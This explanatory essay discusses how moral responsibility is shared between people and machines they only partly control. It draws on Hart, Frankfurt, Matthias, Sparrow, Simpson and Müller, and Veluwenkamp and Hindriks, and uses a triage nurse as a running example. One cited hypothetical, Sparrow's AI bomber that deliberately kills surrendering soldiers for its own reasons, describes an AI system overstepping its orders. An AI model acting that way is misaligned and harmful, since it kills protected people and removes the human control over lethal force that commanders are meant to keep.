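# Shifting moral responsibility between people and machines when people lack full control

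## What does it mean to offload responsibility onto a machine?

Someone is morally responsible for an action or outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Responsibility becomes hard to assign when a person works with a machine that makes part of the decision, such as a pilot with a flight computer, a judge with a program that scores defendants, or a nurse with software that sorts waiting patients. If harm results, the person may accept the blame or try to shift it to the machine. Responsibility offloading means shifting responsibility, or only the feeling or appearance of it, from a person to a machine. Accepting the blame and offloading it are both difficult when the person had only partial control, because she did not fully decide what happened and the machine may not be able to bear blame.

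### Moral, causal, legal and role responsibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone morally responsible is to attribute certain powers and capacities to her and to see her behaviour as arising, in the right way, from her use of them. Normal adults have these capacities, while animals and very young children are usually thought to lack them. Causal responsibility requires only having contributed to an outcome, whether or not blame is fitting. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if she had no reason to expect an explosion, it is doubtful whether she is blameworthy.

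A machine can cause an outcome, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) treats it as an open question whether anything other than a human being can be morally responsible. So "the computer did it" may be true as a statement about causes without settling who or what is to blame.

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story that illustrates several meanings of "responsible". A captain who has lost his ship maintains that exceptional winter storms were responsible, which is a claim about causes. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligence, a civil court holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and the narrator adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* gives the four senses that Hart drew from the story: causal responsibility, liability, mental capacity,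 and the duties that come with a role such as mother, doctor or captain.

A person can be legally liable without being to blame. An employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. Less obviously, a person can also fail in a role duty without being to blame. Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that many role duties cover outcomes as well as efforts. A captain, for example, has to get the people on board safely to their destination, not only try to. A nurse's duty to her patients is plausibly of this kind. It determines what she must attend to beforehand, but not whether she is to blame when a patient dies.

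### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet before blame is fitting, control and knowledge. Aristotle proposed versions of both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* interprets him, the action must originate in the agent, so that it is up to her whether to perform it, and she must be aware of what she is doing or bringing about. Applied to work with machines, the control condition requires that a person could influence what happened in the way that blame presupposes. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what might result.

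Philosophers disagree about how much control a person must have to be blamed. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued against the natural view that a person is responsible only if they could have acted otherwise. In his example, Jones decides on his own to do something while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics answer that the example either assumes determinism, which begs the question against those who think determinism rules out responsibility, or leaves Jones some alternative. The dispute bears on any machine with a stop button that does not work. An operator who sees the danger, does not care and never reaches for the button is in something like Jones's position. She could not have stopped the machine, but that played no part in what she did,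 so she is at least open to blame for not trying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing (starting a treadmill rather than switching on a light), of its moral significance, of its possible consequences and, some argue, of an alternative. Philosophers disagree about how exact his foresight must be. Some require that he foresaw an injury of that very kind, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. The difference is large for a person who supervises software, because she will often know that the program makes mistakes but almost never know which mistake is coming.

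Ignorance does not always excuse. If the fitness centre gave John a manual and he threw it away unread, he can be to blame for Mary's arm because of that earlier choice, which Holly Smith calls a "benighting act". Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding blame for an outcome that a person could not control in an earlier choice that she could. But on a strict view, which Michael Zimmerman and others defend, John is to blame for throwing the manual away only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant. Careless people are seldom aware of that. Opponents reply that this view excuses too many people, such as a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food.

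### Joint activity and the loop

Joint human-machine activity is work in which a person and a machine depend on each other's actions to reach a result. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and it first described people working with other people. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets two tests for joint activity: the parties must intend to work together, and what each one does must depend on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are therefore not engaged in joint activity. To sustain the work, the parties must be able to predict one another, share enough knowledge to communicate with brief signals, and redirect one another as conditions change. They also need a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to keep coordinating and to give notice before dropping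 out.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, thought that no automation that existed or was expected soon could fully enter the compact. They thought some future machine might manage a limited form of it, in the way that a young child or a novice can belong to a team. Machines have changed a great deal since, and this may not be true of all of them now, but the breakdowns the paper describes are still instructive. When ice builds up on an aircraft's wing, the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew notice nothing until the compensation nears its limit, and then they take over late and unprepared.

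Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that a user must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when she recognises a need. These engineering requirements correspond closely to the conditions for blame, because seeing what the machine is doing gives her knowledge and being able to redirect it gives her control. If the machine is badly designed, there may be very little to justify blaming the person nominally in command.

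Writers on automation also classify people as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each of the machine's decisions, a person on the loop may step in to stop one, and a person out of the loop has no part once the machine runs. These labels describe what people are permitted to do, not how much control they have. Someone who has to approve a decision every four seconds is in the loop but may have almost no control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that meaningful control requires, among other things, time and information. It warns against designs that set the human an impossible task, such as a car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in a difficult highway situation.

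The same researchers distinguish real-time control from prior control, which a person exercises before the problem arises. The crew that launches a guided torpedo plays no part at the moment of impact, but it has already made the decision that the torpedo carries out. A person can therefore be out of the loop and still have had a good deal of control. People exercising prior control have longer to think, but they know less about the situation.

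### Feeling less guilty, attracting less blame, deserving less blame

Offloading responsibility onto a machine could mean that a person feels less guilty, that other people blame her less, or that she is in fact less blameworthy. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Distance alone can make people feel less responsible. A pilot who flies a drone from a ground station half a world away hardly experiences the consequences of her actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing gives this as a reason why she may feel less responsible. If she knows what she is doing, the distance does not make her less blameworthy. A loan officer who tells an applicant that "the system" turned him down may escape his anger, but she may still feel guilty because she knows she chose the cut-off herself. A driver whose brakes fail the day after a proper inspection may be blameless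 even though she feels dreadful and her neighbours blame her.

Questionnaires about guilt and surveys of onlookers are therefore evidence of how guilty people feel and what onlookers think, but they cannot establish that a person deserves less blame. That requires an argument about her control and knowledge.

A sense of responsibility has more than one part, and people can apparently accept responsibility in a survey without being ready to act on it. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea of a forward-looking sense of responsibility, a habit of reflecting on what one's actions may do to oneself and others. In the researchers' first study of self-driving cars, respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating the vehicle. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware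 enough to take over from it.

### How control falls short, and who arranged it

People lose control over machines in several ways. In each case, it matters whether they chose the lack of control or someone else imposed it on them.

Klein, Woods and colleagues noted the irony that making a machine more adaptable can make it harder for its user to predict. A driver who turns on an experimental mode for fun has chosen that unpredictability, unlike a driver whose employer installs the same software overnight.

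A machine's reasons may be opaque to the people who rely on it. Judges in several American states have used risk scores for sentencing and parole, and a 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the program calculated the scores, partly because the method was proprietary. A legislature that requires judges to use such a score imposes this opacity on them, but a judge who could ask for an explanation and never does has chosen to rely on a score without understanding it.

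A reviewer may have too little time because her manager set an impossible quota, or she may cause the shortage herself by rushing through her queue to leave early.

An override may be broken, or people may be punished for using it. An override is of little use to someone who expects punishment. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI tools at the bedside, urges hospitals to let nurses override wrong recommendations and report their concerns without fear for their careers. A person can also choose to give up this control, as when she switches the override off because its alarms annoy her.

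Someone else may also have decided how the whole system works long before anyone uses it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability all contributed to the accidents. Researchers who reconstructed them found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she missed the moment when the machine was set to overdose a patient. She was inattentive, but she had developed that habit while using an interface other people had designed.

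People who give up control can look as if they never had it. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft. Two warships nearby had correctly identified it as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the mistake because they thought the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information that they themselves lacked, but they were still free to speak up.

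Many cases are less clear. A nurse who accepts a new system because the alternative is to resign has chosen it only in a limited sense. A person who chooses to give up control is to blame for what follows only if she knew, or should have known, what she was giving up.

### A nurse and a ranking program

Suppose a nurse in an emergency department supervises a program that ranks waiting patients by urgency. The program ranks one man too low, and he dies before a doctor sees him. Nurses interviewed for *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* wanted to get better at checking AI output, which may not match a patient's actual condition. *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from Ohio State University's TDAI institute, describes an experiment in which more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses evaluated three AI tools on ten historical patient cases. David Woods,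 one of the human-factors researchers above, was a coauthor. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, good technology alone does not ensure that people and machines work well together, which is what matters in such settings.

How far the nurse can accept the blame or pass it on depends on how much of that joint work she could steer.

| Her control | The set-up that night | Can she accept the blame? | Can she pass it on? |
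|---|---|---|---|
| Full | She sees the readings behind each rank, has time to check them and can reorder the list with one tap. She notices that the man looks grey and leaves him where he is. | Yes | No |
| Partial | She has forty patients and sees ranks without reasons. She can move someone up only after a colleague countersigns. She notices that the man looks unwell and goes on to the next name. | In part, but she cannot tell how large a part | In part, but no one readily takes it |
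| None | The program sends patients to rooms by itself. The hospital has disabled the override, and she sees the list only afterwards. | She can say the words, but the blame does not fit | She has none to pass on |

She had full control, which gave her everything she needed to reject the program's ranking, so the ranking does not excuse her. The company that sold the program is also blameworthy if it knew of the fault. Its blame need not reduce hers, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

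With no control, she meets neither condition. She may grieve, apologise to the family and feel guilty, and the family may blame her because she was on duty, but none of this makes her blameworthy. That changes if she gave up control herself. Suppose she switched off the override in March because it kept interrupting her, knowing that sick patients might wait longer. She can then be blamed for the death because of that decision.

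Both courses run into trouble when she has only partial control. Suppose she says that the death was her fault. This has some basis, since she had a moment in which she could have gone back to the man, but it overstates her control. She did not know why the program had ranked him low, she had some reason to think it had picked up a sign she had missed, and the countersignature might have come too late anyway. Her role still pushes her towards saying it. If Adams is right that a role can make someone responsible for outcomes as well as efforts, she has left a duty unfulfilled even if she did all that anyone could ask of one nurse with forty patients.

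Suppose instead that she blames the program. She is right that it was a cause of the death, but she can shift blame onto it only if a program can deserve blame. A nurse interviewed for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* said that AI can improve speed but added that "it cannot take responsibility for me." The nurse in our example could instead blame the people behind the program, such as the developer who trained it or the manager who required the countersignature. They can reply that she was there, saw the man, and could have overridden the program. Her limited control is enough to undermine her excuse, but too little to make the death wholly her fault.

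In principle, it seems right for her to accept a share of the blame in proportion to the control she had. This fits the advice in *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* that hospitals should not hold nurses solely accountable for the limits of a system. But she can't work out her share, because she doesn't know which factors the program weighed, whether a faster override would have saved him, or what the hospital knew about earlier errors. Her share also depends on how she came to be in that position. It is smaller if the hospital introduced the countersignature over her objections, and larger if she skipped the training session on the kind of patient the program tends to rank too low, though on Zimmerman's strict view only if she realised at the time the harm that skipping it might cause.

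The shares of responsibility may also add up to less than the death seems to warrant. The developer and the hospital may have been unable to foresee the error, and her own part may be excusable. Blame then seems called for, but no one can justly bear it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. She may still take on all the guilt for a small fault, or distance herself from the death by telling herself that the program killed the man. His family may see it differently again.

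## Who can be blamed when no one fully controlled the machine?

The philosophical debate about responsibility gaps in machines goes back largely to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do in normal use. An operator who has the manual can predict what the machine will do, so she takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility with it. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no one expects a candle to explode.

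Machines that learn from experience do not fit this pattern. Set out as premises, Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to surroundings that its makers cannot fully foresee.
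3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. For a growing number of machines, no person can make up for this by close supervision. The machine works too fast, has information the person lacks, or is useful precisely where no expert is available.
5. So for some of what these machines do, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

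Society has to live with a responsibility gap. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

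People can lose control of a machine by degrees. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that no one can read directly, so its makers have to infer this from tests. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, the tests go out of date, and it improves partly by making errors. These differences affect blame, because a company that stops a network from learning before selling it can at least test the version its customers will use.

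Matthias also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. In one example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. No one is responsible, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the rover steers itself using what it has learned about the terrain, and it also falls into a hole. Matthias needs to explain why losing the second rover leaves a responsibility gap when losing the first was only an accident. Part of his answer seems to be that he expects losses like the second to become common.

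### Sparrow's autonomous bomber

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case that is harder to dismiss as an accident. An aircraft directed by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the killing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify it. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when a machine does it.

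The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less responsible the programmers are for what it does, just as parents stop being responsible for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer accepted a risk when she sent the weapon out, as an officer does when she orders artillery fire that may land off target. Sparrow grants that this makes her responsible if the weapon's autonomy means only that it is unpredictable. But he is imagining a weapon that really chooses its own targets, and he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for choices she did not control.

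The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow holds that an agent can be responsible only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. The suffering must be such that if we punished the machine and later found it innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will meet this test. A machine that did would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

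Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He allows for occasional accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias expects society to keep its learning machines and find some way to deal with the responsibility gap.

Sparrow's concession about artillery creates a problem for Matthias. A lift that learns traffic patterns is unpredictable, but it does not choose its own goals. By Sparrow's reasoning, whoever puts the lift to use accepts the risk that it will go wrong, so unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap.

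Sparrow compares the autonomous weapon he describes to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control but is too young to be responsible. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give someone a task they aren't competent to do, even if the task is permissible, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

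They accept that there can be a gap in responsibility in other cases. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, no one was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. A military robot is different because someone arms it and sends it out, which no adult had done with those boys.

This reply works well when a commander deploys a weapon she knows is error-prone, but it is less convincing if the weapon has passed demanding tests and makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because deploying it may not be negligent.

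### Blame for earlier choices

Matthias's first premise ties responsibility to control, and few of his critics reject that. Many argue that he looks for control too late in the sequence of events. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that many apparent responsibility gaps are not real because responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice. One of their examples is a drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash but could have decided not to drive.

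They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers, safety officers and regulators. In their example, safety officers at an industrial plant fail to introduce crucial safety measures, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators have an excuse because the measures were not their job, but the safety officers are to blame, even if they were nowhere near the machine.

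The drunk driver is blameworthy because of her own earlier choice. At the plant, other people made the earlier choices, so those choices don't make the operators blameworthy.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that our everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to handle new technology. Recklessness and negligence are two such ideas. A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and a negligent person fails to take the care she should. Either can be blamed without having controlled the outcome, as long as she could control the risk.

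The lift manufacturer could not control where the lift went that morning, but it did control whether to sell a lift that might strand people and whether to warn buyers. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate issue and adds that no safer system may have been available. But if the manufacturer could have sold a safer lift or given a warning, we can trace blame to its earlier choice not to do so.

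Another reply comes from Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-driving cars and military robots act under the supervision of people who set their goals and can stop or update them, so those people are the natural candidates for responsibility. This is plausible when someone is watching and can step in. It is less plausible for Matthias's lung-cancer program, which was meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist to check its diagnoses. The people in charge there can choose the program, monitor its results and withdraw it, but they cannot supervise each diagnosis. Whether this prior control, as the previous section called it, is enough to justify blame depends on what they could foresee.

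### A machine that harms one person in 10,000

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone each time it runs, and its owner runs it 5,000 times a day. The expected number of injuries is 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 a day, or an average of one every two days. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one injury in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Period | Uses | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
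|---|---|---|---|
| One use | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| One day | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| One week | 35,000 | 3.5 | 97% |
| One year | 1,825,000 | 182.5 | practically certain |

The owner can be almost sure that the machine will injure someone this week, but she cannot tell who it will be, and each person who comes to the machine will very probably be fine.

Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind. He wrote that a figure such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question." He is right that knowing the rate gives no one control over a particular injury. But the owner can use the rate to predict what will happen if she keeps running the machine, and she controls whether to run it.

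Suppose an engineer tells the owner that a cheap repair would halve the risk, and she refuses it. About 91 people a year will suffer injuries that the repair would have prevented. She is reckless, and tracing can justify blaming her for exposing people to the avoidable risk. It can plausibly justify blaming her for those injuries too, since the engineer warned her about that kind of harm.

About half of the 182 victims would have been hurt anyway, and no one can tell which ones. For each victim, there is only an even chance that the repair would have prevented the injury. She can be to blame for about 91 injuries a year although no one can show that she is to blame for any particular one. She also did not single anyone out, so she does not deserve the blame we would give someone who picks a victim.

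Tracing also gives no basis for blame when the earlier choice was justified. Suppose people doing the same work by hand would injure 1 person in 4,000, which is 1.25 injuries a day or about 456 a year. The machine then prevents roughly 274 injuries a year. If no safer machine is available and the owner has taken every reasonable precaution, we can trace the remaining injuries to her decision to run the machine, but that decision was not wrong.

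Simpson and Müller describe this situation using a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. An engineer might reasonably build a bridge that will not survive a flood expected once in 300 years, because the money would do more good elsewhere. If that flood comes, the deaths are no one's fault. With some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. If a malaria drug may acceptably cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, we cannot tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug meets that standard. The company may owe the patient compensation without being to blame.

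They apply the same reasoning to weapons. A military robot must expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. If a robot meets both conditions and still kills a civilian, they think there may be no one to blame. They agree with Sparrow that there can be deaths in war for which no one is to blame, but deny that this alone makes the weapon wrong to use.

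A low average risk is not always enough, because the risk may fall on a few people. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 by making 19 million people much safer, but it raises the risk for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000, five times their original risk, for the sake of the others. Lenman argues that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected.

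The machine in our example could have a similar hidden problem. Suppose all the danger lies in a tenth of its uses, say those involving people below a certain height. Each of those 500 daily uses would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, and there would still be one injury every two days. An owner who knows this still cannot name the next victim, but she knows which group is at risk and could protect it. If she does nothing, it is much easier to blame her.

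The machine's operators may know much less than its owner. Suppose 250 operators each use it 20 times a day. Over a working year of 250 days, about 61% of them will see no injuries. They may believe that the machine is safe, while the owner receives an injury report every other working day. It would be unfair to blame an operator for ignoring a pattern that only the owner could see.

### Is there really a gap?

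Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Daniel Tigard argues that holding one another responsible is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Others ask those who believe in gaps to say exactly when one arises and why that would be so bad.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. It also distinguishes a gap, where no one is to blame, from two kinds of ignorance about who is to blame. If you step in chewing gum, someone is to blame for dropping it, but you will never find out who. The second kind is the problem of many hands, as when mistakes by several people caused the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise to capsize in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that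 the real challenge with AI is an abundance of responsibility.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent does, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

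The argument assumes that the machine cannot take the blame itself. It also depends on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition of a gap, under which blame really is fitting. If a gap is instead a harm for which blame only *seems* called for, as in the previous section, there is no contradiction. They accept that other definitions are also useful.

They also explain why people might see gaps where there are none. People forget that a bad outcome can be an accident, or overlook designers and managers who are indirectly to blame. People also compare machines with adult humans, as Sparrow does when he points out that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child is a better comparison, and we do not think something has gone wrong with morality whenever a young child causes harm and no one is to blame.

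Part of this dispute is about words. If a machine injures someone although everyone involved took proper care, Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it an accident. They could still agree on every fact about who deserves blame, but disagree about whether something is missing when no one does. Sparrow thinks something is missing, because he believes we owe it to our enemies and their families that someone answers for their deaths. Calling the deaths accidents does not meet that demand. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats an older one about how much weight to give reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude.

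### Control gaps and meaningful human control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to speak of "control gaps". They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but it can be built to behave as if it had it. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Drunk drivers have a control gap, and so does a self-driving car whose makers never prepared it for roadworks.

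A control gap is wrong when it exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver does this even if she gets home safely, whereas a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes has exposed others only to an acceptable risk. The acceptable level of risk can be lower for machines than for people, because we may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not flaws that an engineer could have removed.

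Designers, manufacturers and regulators therefore have a duty to prevent control gaps and to close any that appear. They break this duty if they build, sell or license a machine that exposes people to an unacceptable risk, even if it never hurts anyone. If it does hurt someone, they are indirectly to blame for the injury. Unlike Sparrow, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not think this duty forbids autonomous machines as such. A manufacturer can close a control gap by improving the machine, giving people better control over it or adding safety barriers. A regulator can also restrict where the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

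With this approach, we can ask who has done wrong before anyone is harmed. But it relies on a separate judgement about which risks are acceptable. To decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury is too high, for example, we need to know how dangerous the alternatives are, what a safer machine would cost and who bears the risk.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control" as a way of closing responsibility gaps. The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the moral reasons that apply in its situation. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and how she can influence it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use these conditions as one way to close control gaps.

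A triage program that moves patients down the list because they complain less would fail the tracking condition, since complaining less is not a reason to wait longer. Another program could respond to the right reasons and rank patients well, but it would fail the tracing condition if no one at the hospital or the developer understood those reasons. Giving someone a stop button does not guarantee that a system meets either condition. A system may meet both without anyone approving each decision, if someone who understands it has set it up to respond to the right reasons.

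The tracing condition is related to the tracing of blame, but it applies before something goes wrong rather than after. It requires designers and managers to make sure that someone is in a position to understand and influence the machine, so that if it causes harm, it will be harder for everyone to plead ignorance.

### Can a machine share the blame?

If no person deserves enough blame, perhaps the machine deserves the rest. People do blame machines in surveys, but survey responses cannot establish whether machines deserve blame.

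In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) argues that the agent who performs an action is often more than one human being. A student who finds a book through an online library catalogue could not have done so without the database and the software, so Hanson counts all three together as the agent. If responsibility belongs to whoever acts, it belongs to this larger whole. He does not claim that today's computers can be responsible on their own.

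An obvious objection is that we do not punish or reward tools. Hanson replies that we consider punishment only after deciding who is responsible. Courts, for example, often decide whether a defendant is guilty before they turn to the penalty. But this order does not show that responsibility and punishment are unconnected. Before deciding guilt, a court also has to be satisfied that the defendant is the kind of being that can be guilty.

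Hanson also points out that a person with a gun is more dangerous than the same person without one. That is true, but it shows only that the gun affects what happens, which is a good reason to take the gun away but not to blame it.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that neither robots nor combinations of people and robots can be morally responsible. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on its history. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because it is a product of engineering. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. Critics can reply that parents and schools also shape people's values without making them any less responsible as adults. Hakli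 and Mäkelä therefore need to show that engineering undermines autonomy in a way that upbringing does not. Their argument also concerns robots far more capable than a triage program, which lacks the capacities of a moral agent.

Another proposal would divide responsibility according to ability. When an adult and a child do something together, we hold the adult more responsible because she can foresee more and has more ways to intervene. A machine may process more data and react faster than the person working with it, so in some respects it resembles the adult, and perhaps it should carry the larger share of responsibility.

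The comparison leaves out the most important difference between the adult and the child, which is that the adult understands why it matters if someone gets hurt. Adults bear more responsibility because of this understanding, not because they think faster. A machine can predict an injury accurately without it. Supporters of the proposal must also explain what it would mean to hold a machine responsible if no one can punish it, and why a machine should count as a partner during a task but as a tool once someone has switched it off.

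*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* emphasizes that present machines cannot be affected by punishment or blame. It leaves open whether future machines might feel pain, but notes that pain would not be enough to make them morally responsible. We do not hold dogs morally responsible for knocking over a vase, even though they feel pain.

For now, the case against blaming machines is stronger than the case for it. That doesn't mean people must take on whatever blame we cannot give to the machine, because, as we saw earlier, the total amount of blame isn't fixed.

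### The retribution gap

Even if no one deserves blame, people may still want to punish someone. In 2016 John Danaher called this mismatch a "retribution gap". When someone is seriously injured, people tend to look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. Robots will cause more of these injuries as they take over more work, but they are not fitting targets for punishment, and their makers and users will often not be guilty enough to deserve it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists Danaher among several writers who have discussed the worry that there would be no one to punish, and describes Sparrow's version as the fullest.

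Unlike Matthias's argument, Danaher's rests partly on a claim about human psychology. It could be correct even if Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that responsibility gaps do not exist. If a death was an accident, blaming someone is not fitting, but the victim's family may still want to. One danger is that they will find a scapegoat, most likely the person standing closest to the machine.

How we should respond to a retribution gap is less clear. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer will see no injustice in leaving an innocent person unpunished, however angry the public is. Someone who doubts that anyone deserves to suffer may even welcome the gap as a chance to rely less on punishment. Danaher's argument gives both of them a reason to protect innocent people whom an angry public might want punished, and no reason to punish them.

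### The nurse with partial control

The nurse from the previous section, whose patient died after she went on to the next name, risks becoming such a scapegoat. Sparrow discusses a fighter pilot in a similar position. A computer interprets the radar data and shows the pilot which aircraft are probably friendly and which are hostile. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but he relies on information he has no time to check. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold him responsible if the computer was wrong. The nurse also made the final decision in a limited sense, relying on a judgement she could not check.

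Unlike the pilot, she had her own evidence for doubting the program, because the man looked unwell. If a careful nurse with forty patients would have stopped to look at him again, she was negligent and deserves some blame. She deserves none if a careful nurse would have gone on because several other patients looked just as ill. The answer depends on what she could see at the time, so knowing that he died doesn't settle it.

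How much the hospital can be blamed depends on its earlier choices. It hid the program's reasons from her, so she could neither understand a bad rank nor explain it to a colleague. Unless someone else on duty could understand and explain it, the system probably failed the tracing condition that night. The countersignature requirement also made it harder for her to act on her doubts. If the managers could easily have changed either arrangement, they left a control gap open, and the obstacles they created partly excuse her.

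The developer may have known things that no one in the hospital did. Suppose that the program ranks a dangerously ill patient too low once in every 10,000 patients, and that hospitals use it for a total of 5,000 patients a day. Across these hospitals, it makes this mistake about once every two days. A nurse who sees 40 patients a night would see it about once in 250 nights, so she has little chance of noticing a pattern. If most of the mistakes involve older patients who have an infection but no fever, and the developer knew this and warned no one, the developer deserves much of the blame. If the developer did warn the hospital and the nurse read the warning, she had a stronger reason to go back to an older man who looked unwell.

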